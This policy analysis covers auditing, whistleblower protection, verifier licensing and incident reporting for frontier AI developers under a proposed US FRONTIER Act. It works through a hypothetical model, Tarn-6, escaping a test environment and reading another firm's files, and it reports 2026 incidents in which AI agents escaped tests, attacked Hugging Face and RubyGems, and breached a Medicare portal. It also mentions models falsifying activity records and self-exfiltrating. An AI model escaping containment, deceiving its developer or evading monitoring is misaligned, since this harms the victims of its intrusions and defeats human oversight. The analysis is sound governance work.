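A ban on false statements can make a developer more careful about what it publishes, even if no auditor checks it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in the report it publishes with each new model. Suppose Tarn reported only its first, inconclusive virology trial and wrote that it had found no statistically significant effect. The sentence would be accurate, but Tarn would know that a larger trial had found a significant effect. The words "false impression" should cover this. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

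It applies only to those model reports, however. The clause wouldn't apply if Tarn wrote in its framework that 40 people could reach the weights when it knew that 400 could, or if an executive lied to the compliance auditor, although hiding records would breach the duty to give access. Other clauses penalise false information in a developer's registration and misrepresentations by very large developers in their responses to IVO assessments. California's SB 53 has a broader ban. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Congress could copy that wording and extend it to cover statements to auditors.

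Such a ban is useful only if somebody can discover the lie. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, but the FRONTIER Act gives American officials much less direct access. The Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance to repeat an earlier finding or to see whether the company made the recommended corrections. Officials could also obtain the IVO's supporting materials. But the bill gives them no general power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or examine its systems. They couldn't order an extra assessment of a middle-tier developer, and would depend mainly on the yearly audit and the company's own reports.

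Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they may know that a record is wrong or that a meeting never took place. According to a September 2026 New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. An auditor reading the approved release documents might never have learned of those warnings.

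Employees who speak up about their company can risk losing a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

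SB 53 addresses that problem by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tarn's safety researchers would qualify. A sales engineer whose manager told her to switch off the filters might not, and would then have to rely on general employment law.

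The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan prepared in June, protected whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act came out of that broader draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), but its July text doesn't protect them. The bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. That wouldn't help the sales engineer much, because a missing filter isn't a critical safety incident unless it leads to one. If Tarn worked out that she had made the report and fired her, the bill would offer her no remedy.

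A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would make it illegal to retaliate against employees who expose AI security flaws, legal violations or dangerous practices, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, judge that the bill meets most of what a strong law requires, but suggest changes to the risks and people it covers, its penalties and remedies, and the channels for reporting. Retaliation would still be hard to prove under any such law, since an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal.

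There is some evidence that insiders find what official checks miss. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* credits whistleblowers' tips with nearly $53 billion, around 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The law firm is campaigning for the AI bill. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because fraud against the government leaves a trail of payments and successful whistleblowers can receive a share of the money. Someone who reports a skipped safety test gets no such reward. Brundage and colleagues would add bounties at level 4 for employees who reveal unaccounted computing power.

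### Box-ticking, leaks and cost

Auditors approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company, and Wirecard, the German payments company, before both collapsed in fraud. Critics expect AI audits to fail in the same way, with auditors confirming that each document exists but missing what matters. The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because its auditors measure a developer against rules the developer wrote. If Tarn's auditor found a serious danger that the framework didn't mention, the required contents of her report wouldn't include it.

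To address this danger, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and search for unexpected failures, as penetration testers do, instead of working through a list the company supplies. They also want each report to state its level of assurance, because the public tends to think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. These remedies are sensible, but they depend on auditors being willing to offend a client, which in turn depends on who chooses and pays them.

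Developers worry more about secrets. Every auditor with access to weights or training methods is another person a foreign government could bribe or hack, and a firm that audits two rivals might carry ideas from one to the other. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members can read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises with monitored computers, and the audit firm could split the most sensitive files among several people.

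Software may eventually reduce the risk of leaks further. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but so far only with small models that aren't in commercial use. Until such tools work on frontier models, some risk will remain. The developer also shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, or it could train its next model to pass them.

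These companies can easily afford an audit. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, and a $1 million audit would be 0.3% of that. Staff time is a more reasonable complaint, since the engineers who can explain the logs are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing the filters. A very large developer would need the yearly audit and at least two IVO reports a year, with some overlap in the records they cover. Nothing in the bill appears to stop the developer from hiring one qualified firm for both jobs, which would save its staff from answering the same questions twice.

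Brundage and colleagues argue that careful developers should want audits. Without them, a company that spends heavily on safeguards has no good way to set itself apart from a rival that makes the same claims and spends nothing. A credible audit could help the careful company win government contracts or get insurance for harm caused by AI, which some insurers now refuse to cover.

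## How can private verifiers be kept independent and competent?

Tarn's auditor found the missing filters and exposed the company to a penalty of up to $100 million. A year later Tarn needs an auditor again, and under the FRONTIER Act it could hire someone else. The auditor knows this before she signs her report, and so does every firm that wants to replace her. An auditor who wants to keep a client can go easy on it without lying, for example by checking 50 accounts instead of 2,000 or accepting a manager's explanation without asking for the logs.

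The small number of clients makes this worse. If there are only about five frontier developers, as Khan counts, a verifier that loses one loses at least a fifth of its possible customers. Verifiers also need competent staff, and because much of the expertise is inside the developers, they will often have to recruit from the companies they check.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on how payment and selection affect auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons,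 measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

The system's rules already included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

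The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
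- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

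Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some cheating continued, as auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

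About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Part of the effect was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The plants had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

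Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks alone would still give auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the work.

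Much of this carries over to a compliance audit of an AI developer. A second team could compare Tarn's 2,000 accounts with the approved list and should get the same answer as the first. An adequacy assessment depends partly on guesses about probability, so a second team can't check it by repeating a measurement, and there is no basis for paying assessors according to their accuracy.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to make random assignment meaningful. A draw among two or three AI verifiers would be much easier to predict. But if five developers each produced two adequacy reports a year, a regulator could examine all ten closely.

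### Company accounts and aircraft

American accounting firms largely policed one another through peer review until Enron collapsed. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their audits, and can investigate and fine the firms. The Act also restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits.

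Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, because it can't separate the board's effect from those of the new duties for executives and higher penalties for fraud in the same law. But the board's method of inspection would suit AI well, because an inspector can tell from the working papers whether an auditor did the tests listed in the report, even when nobody can say what the right conclusion was. However, the board spreads its costs over thousands of audits, and an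 AI equivalent would have perhaps a few dozen.

Aviation is closer to AI in having few major companies, since Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over the employees who do this work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

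An AI verifier would be a separate firm, so its staff would have a weaker conflict of interest than engineers on Boeing's payroll. The problem of expertise applies more directly to AI. Officials who stop doing technical work gradually lose the ability to notice when the people doing it are wrong. An Under Secretary who licensed verifiers but had no staff able to examine a model would likewise become unable to spot verifiers' mistakes.

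### Choosing and paying the verifier

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It would also bar the developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the audit's results. These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer that disliked the findings could still pay its auditor in full and hire a more lenient one the next year.

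For IVOs, the bill leaves the details to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and checks on the IVO's own staff and leaders. Those checks could quickly become difficult. An engineer who leaves Tarn for an IVO may still own $2 million of Tarn's shares, and a favourable report would raise their value. If she owned shares in Tarn's main rival instead, she might benefit more from a harsh report.

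Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. A long wait before becoming an auditor would exclude many of the few qualified people, and their knowledge would be out of date by the time they could use it. Keeping new recruits off audits of their former employer for a few years would be enough. The rule should be stricter for auditors who leave to join a developer, because an auditor who hopes for a job at a company she audits may go easy on it.

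Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, would also change how verifiers are paid. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers pay examination fees into a fund administered by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. This arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat. The fund would do little by itself if Tarn still chose which verifier was paid.

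The same plan limits the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. With only five clients in the market, even a moderate limit leaves room for few competing verifiers. If each developer pays the same fee to one verifier, and verifiers have no other income, a 25% limit means that every verifier needs at least four clients, so the market has room for only one. A 50% limit leaves room for two. Verifiers could also earn money elsewhere, such as by checking AI systems for banks, but they might then have less time for frontier AI. ARI recognises the difficulty and would set the limit according to the market's size.

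If the government assigns verifiers, Tarn can't shop for a lenient one. But officials might favour a well-connected firm, or send a hostile verifier to a company the president dislikes. Choosing at random among the qualified firms would reduce both dangers, though it could still fail in a very small market. If there are three IVOs, and one has advised Tarn while another has just hired Tarn's head of safety, only the third is eligible.

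Trahan's updated version of the FRONTIER Act, which she summarised in November, may change the rules on selection and access. For government assignment to work, the text would need to specify who pays, when a developer can object and what happens if no suitable IVO is available. Assignment would also make guaranteed access more important, because a company that can't choose its verifier may try to withhold information from it instead. The July text already penalises a developer that denies an IVO access. A stronger guarantee could add a quick way to settle disputes, so that Tarn couldn't argue about a set of logs until the report was due.

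Verifiers also need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose whichever auditor asks for the least access. ARI would have the government itself inspect verifiers' work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment, which could serve as a back-check if a different IVO did it. The bill doesn't specify how often this should happen. A published minimum, such as the 20% in Gujarat, would give every IVO a reason to expect a back-check.

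### What the FRONTIER Act's licence requires

A would-be IVO must file a plan with the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the tests and methods the applicant will use, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how its methods will keep up with the technology. It also lists subcontractors and staff qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

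The regulations must require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence in six situations:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- The IVO loses its independence from the industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaches its duties under the Act.
- Models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

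An IVO can avoid the last of these by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them, and that its own work wasn't deficient.

This exception is fair, since an IVO can't force Tarn to fix anything. But it has odd effects on what an IVO will want to write. Suppose an IVO notices a weakness in Tarn's filters and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that it will lead to a failure and cost the IVO its licence. If the licence is worth $50 million in future profit, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $50,000 a year:

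1/1,000 × $50 million = $50,000

Tarn's contract brings the IVO $5 million a year in profit. If reporting the weakness makes Tarn 5 percentage points more likely to switch to another IVO, the report costs more than silence:

0.05 × $5 million = $250,000

On these figures, an IVO that cared only about money would keep quiet about any weakness that had less than a 1 in 200 chance per year of leading to the loss of its licence. Many of the dangers the law is meant to prevent are probably rarer than that.

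If the government assigns the IVO and Tarn can't replace it, the IVO risks almost nothing by reporting a fault. It has a reason to report every weakness it can think of and to recommend the most drastic remedy for each, because the exception protects it only if the recommended corrections were adequate. Tarn might have 14 days to respond to 200 recommendations, and the one that matters could be hard to find among them. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and explain how confident they are in each. Government assignment therefore needs rules about the quality of reports as well as the independence of IVOs.

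The bill also leaves unclear when a model has failed. Under its definition, a model falls short when its expected benefits don't outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could be true of a model that has never hurt anyone. The Under Secretary could therefore revoke a licence because a second IVO made a less favourable estimate, even if both estimates were reasonable. An official who wanted firmer evidence might wait for a disaster. The regulations should define failure by something testable, such as whether another team can bypass in an afternoon a filter that the IVO called secure.

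Revocation may also be too severe to use, and the bill lists no fine or temporary suspension for an IVO that does poor work. If three IVOs served the whole market, closing one would leave its clients without a verifier and give the other two more work than they could handle. The Under Secretary would then be tempted to overlook poor work. Accounting had a similar problem when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, which reduced the number of large international accounting firms from five to four.

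The threat of losing its licence matters all the more because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model that it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious physical injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly overlooked Tarn's virology trial and an outbreak followed, the victims' families couldn't sue it for negligence.

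This protection has a practical basis, because a firm with 50 employees could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, and few people would start a firm that faced such liability. ARI would allow limited protection only while the government was examining the same area, and would reduce it as verifiers took over the main responsibility. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted protection for auditors who follow established best practices, but warn against leaving a liability gap. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at an amount the IVO must insure. The insurer would then have a reason to check how careful the IVO was.

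### Lenient verifiers or too few of them

Supporters of the bill expect competition to improve verifiers. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. King argues that no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements on the bill from Lori Trahan's office.

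Gujarat's factories also wanted quick and cheap auditors, and competition pushed the price of audits below the cost of doing them. A developer that needs to convince insurers or government customers may value a strict verifier, but one that only needs to satisfy the law has no reason to. King relies on the threat of losing their licence to keep verifiers honest, but that threat is least credible when there are few verifiers.

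The danger of leniency grows if a favourable verdict also protects the developer in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could seek voluntary certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This protection would attract developers, but it would also make a lenient certifier much more valuable to them.

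Strict licensing could also leave too few verifiers. The Under Secretary would run a new office and would have to approve every element of each plan, in a field where experts still disagree about methods. Very large developers wouldn't have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take a client, so slow licensing would delay that duty, and it would never begin if the office licensed nobody. AVERI, which promotes outside auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

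Licensing the first IVO could create the opposite problem. It would start the one-year compliance period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take only one client. If no other IVO had a licence by the end of the year, all but one of those developers would be unable to comply. The bill could instead start the period once licensed IVOs had enough capacity for all the companies that needed them.

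New firms would also struggle to cover their costs while they wait for a license. For example, an applicant that needs 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each would have to find $15 million to get through an 18-month licensing process before earning its first fee. The investors who understand the business best have often invested in AI companies too, and taking their money could prevent the applicant from being found independent. Grants or a government loan would avoid this conflict, at least if the funder had no say in the verifier's findings.

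Narrower licences would let more verifiers enter the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of certification with endorsements for particular specialties, and ARI would accredit verifiers separately for each area of risk. A laboratory of eight biologists could then qualify to examine virology risks without expertise in cyberattacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO needs a plan for the whole assessment but can subcontract parts of it. As subcontractors, the biologists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, which would remain responsible for their work.

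The bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report on the market every year. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand and identify barriers to entry. It would also evaluate how independent they were from the AI industry and recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after enactment, perhaps only months after the first licence, so it could cover the licensing office more than the verifiers. Later reports could show whether one developer was supplying most of an IVO's income. The GAO cannot correct the problems it finds, so Congress or the Under Secretary would have to act.

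### Should government do the checking first?

ARI thinks Congress shouldn't build the system around a market that doesn't exist. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that its private market would take years to develop. ARI proposes that government staff examine every covered developer at first. Private verifiers could join later, one area of risk at a time, but only after an official certified against fixed criteria that enough capacity existed.

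In the second phase, a government team and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each area. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Any large difference between two examinations would prompt a review. The second phase is especially attractive because it would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. A verifier that always found fewer problems than the government team would soon have to explain why. The government would also keep doing some examinations permanently, so that its staff could still judge the verifiers' work.

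The main objection is that the government isn't ready either. ARI lists five areas of risk, so five developers would need 25 examinations in each round, even with only one examiner per area. At $1 million each, the examinations would cost $25 million, well above CAISI's yearly budget. Third Way, a Washington think tank that wants mandatory testing, puts that budget at $15 million in *Check Before Launch*, higher than the Associated Press figure, and considers it too little for reliable assessments. ARI therefore asks for dedicated funding and hiring powers, and suggests that a national laboratory's special pay rules could help attract staff.

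Starting with government could also delay the private market, since verifiers would have no compulsory work in the first phase and little chance to prove themselves. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says in his statement on the FRONTIER Act that federal third-party evaluation is a good way to build capacity fast. ARI replies that its plan would still work if a private market never appeared. That is an advantage, but it depends on Congress funding the examiners every year.

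The two plans also differ on which work can safely be given to private verifiers. ARI would eventually let them check compliance but would always have the government judge adequacy. The FRONTIER Act would give private firms both jobs from the start, although a lenient verdict on adequacy is the hardest kind for a second examiner to expose. ARI's division fits the Gujarat evidence better. If Congress prefers to begin with IVOs, it could still have officials take part in a few adequacy assessments each year, which would require far fewer staff than having officials examine every developer.

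## Who receives incident reports, and what happens to them?

Even a strict verifier sees a developer only at intervals. An intruder copied the weights of Tarn-5 between visits, and officials heard about the theft only because Tarn told them. Governments will get much of their news about failures inside AI companies in the same way. A lot therefore depends on which events developers must report, who reads the reports and what those readers can do in response.

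### Emergency response, enforcement and learning

Emergency response has to be fast. A thief with the weights of Tarn-5 can run the model without its filters, so companies that make DNA to order would want a warning within hours. Other developers that store their weights in the same way would want one just as quickly. An agency with staff on duty at night and contacts across the industry is best placed to receive these reports. It has to be free to pass on names and technical details, which a promise of strict secrecy would make harder.

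The natural recipient for enforcement is an attorney general, who wants to know whether Tarn broke its own framework and needs a report that a court will accept as evidence. Tarn's lawyers know this, so they will edit the report until it is accurate, short and of little use to anyone trying to work out what went wrong.

Learning from incidents depends on having candid reports and many of them to compare. Someone who receives reports from every developer may notice that four of them had the same weakness in their test environments, even if none of the four failures looked serious alone. Engineers will describe their mistakes more fully if doing so can't lead to a penalty for their company. These are reasons to send reports to a recipient with no power to punish, to promise not to use a report against its sender, and to publish reports widely without names.

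One office could manage all of this if it sent urgent details to responders at once and kept the engineers' account of the cause from prosecutors. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead send the same incident reports to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to any state attorney general who opted in. Those attorneys general could then sue the developer for breaking the Act's reporting and transparency rules.

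### What a developer must report

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Reportable incident | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception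 of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Standard deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Yes, plus regular risk summaries from large developers | Yes, if at least partly in New York | Uncertain for models never placed on the EU market | Yes, plus regular risk summaries from large developers |
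| Publication | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly report | No routine publication | Anonymous yearly totals to Congress and the president from 2028 |

The California and federal definitions have almost the same four categories, but California counts the theft of weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, a condition the federal bill doesn't have. Tarn told the state about the theft of its weights, although SB 53 didn't require it to. The federal bill's sponsors shortened the deadline from the 15 days in their June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

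If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the FRONTIER Act gives the developer 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. This suits a threat to a particular building, but a county sheriff can do little about stolen model weights, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies respond to cyberattacks, isn't a law enforcement agency. The Under Secretary might not hear of the emergency for another two days. Requiring the developer to send both notices within 24 hours would add almost no work.

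The federal 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so Tarn couldn't put off the report until it had finished investigating. But a developer that monitors its models badly may never learn enough to have to report. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

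### One escape under four sets of rules

Suppose Tarn is testing an unreleased model, Tarn-6, for hacking skill in a closed environment. At nine on a Monday morning, an engineer finds that the model has escaped and entered the systems of Marl, a fictional software company, where it read some customer files. Tarn shuts the model down by noon. Nobody is harmed, and the clean-up costs Marl $2 million. Tarn-6 took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is a frontier model under both American definitions.

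In California, Tarn probably has nothing to report. Tarn-6 escaped its developer's control, but no one died or suffered an injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Only the deception category could apply. Tarn would have to find that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its controls or monitoring, for instance by falsifying its activity records. The test also mustn't have been designed to bring out that behaviour, and the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Recommendations for amending SB 53, which appear alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, describe this last condition as a judgement that a developer can't make with confidence. A company could therefore defend not reporting the escape, though a cautious one would report it.

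Tarn doesn't have to report the event under New York's definition either, so the state's shorter deadline makes no difference. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more demanding. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

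In Europe, the answer depends on how one reads the phrase "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The phrase comes from the Commission's guidelines, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident fits the case badly. Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Marl isn't critical infrastructure, and reading its files doesn't seem to count as harm to property, because LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects here. On the Act's wording alone, Tarn would have no duty to report.

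A breach "related to" a model could mean only an attack on the model, or it could also include an attack by the model. LawAI thinks it covers both. One of the guidelines' examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice is worded more broadly and covers any breach that the model's involvement led to "directly or indirectly". LawAI's reading also fits the rules' purpose of informing the AI Office about systemic risks, which the Code lists as including cyber offences. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and neither defines how bad a breach must be to count as serious. If this attack counts as a serious breach, the Code gives Tarn five days to report it.

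It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers Tarn-6, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development. That argument is weaker if Tarn never meant to sell Tarn-6, even if Marl is in Paris. But European customers already use Tarn-5, and according to LawAI's analysis, the involvement of a marketed model would trigger the duty to report. On that analysis, if Tarn-5 was involved in the intrusion, the report would have to cover every model that played a significant role.

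The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four texts that would fairly clearly require a report. "Loss of control" alone would trigger the requirement, and Tarn's 72 hours to report would end at nine on Thursday morning. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so Tarn might argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off by noon. That reading would be strained, because Tarn-6 had until then been somewhere Tarn had prohibited. The Under Secretary could prevent the argument by issuing guidance with examples.

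None of these reporting duties would require Tarn to tell Marl, which most urgently needs to know. Tarn would probably tell Marl anyway, to limit the damage and any lawsuit, and other laws or a contract might require it to. Still, a reporting rule designed for emergencies should itself require notifying the victim.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part.

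OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. Congress had apparently heard about it by the week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, when Houchin referred to an escape from a testing environment. LawAI is not sure the disclosure was the success for European law that it appears to be, because OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report, and it handled two earlier incidents differently.

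In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach.

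The same company, under the same European rules and within a few months, reported one intrusion and did not report another. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Hugging Face attack may also have been much harder to keep quiet, since it hit a well-known company with its own security staff. Either explanation is a reason to make the reporting duty clearer, because a regulator learns least from reports about events that would have become public anyway.

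A 72-hour rule helps only if the developer knows about the breach. In the Australian case, the public accounts don't establish when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, such a rule would have produced a report months earlier. If it discovered the breach in September while reviewing old records, the failure was in its monitoring. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have gone to the U.S. government, and the bill doesn't require anyone there to tell the Australian government.

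American lawmakers had to improvise a response to the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, as Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August. In California, an executive order directed state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover loss of control like that in the Hugging Face attack.

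California can't yet show how its current definition has worked. There will be no official count until Cal OES reports to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, and it must send the first report by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first count may well be zero or close to it, which would be hard to interpret because a definition that requires injury would produce a low number even in a year with many escapes.

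### After the report arrives

Suppose Tarn's report about Tarn-6 reaches the Under Secretary on Thursday. An official first has to find out whether the danger is over, for instance whether a copy of the model could still be running on one of Marl's machines. The official then has to find out who else is exposed, since other developers may use the same software to isolate their tests. The damage so far is a poor guide to urgency, because a $2 million intrusion by a model that may still be loose deserves a faster response than a $50 million accident that has ended. Ziosi lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

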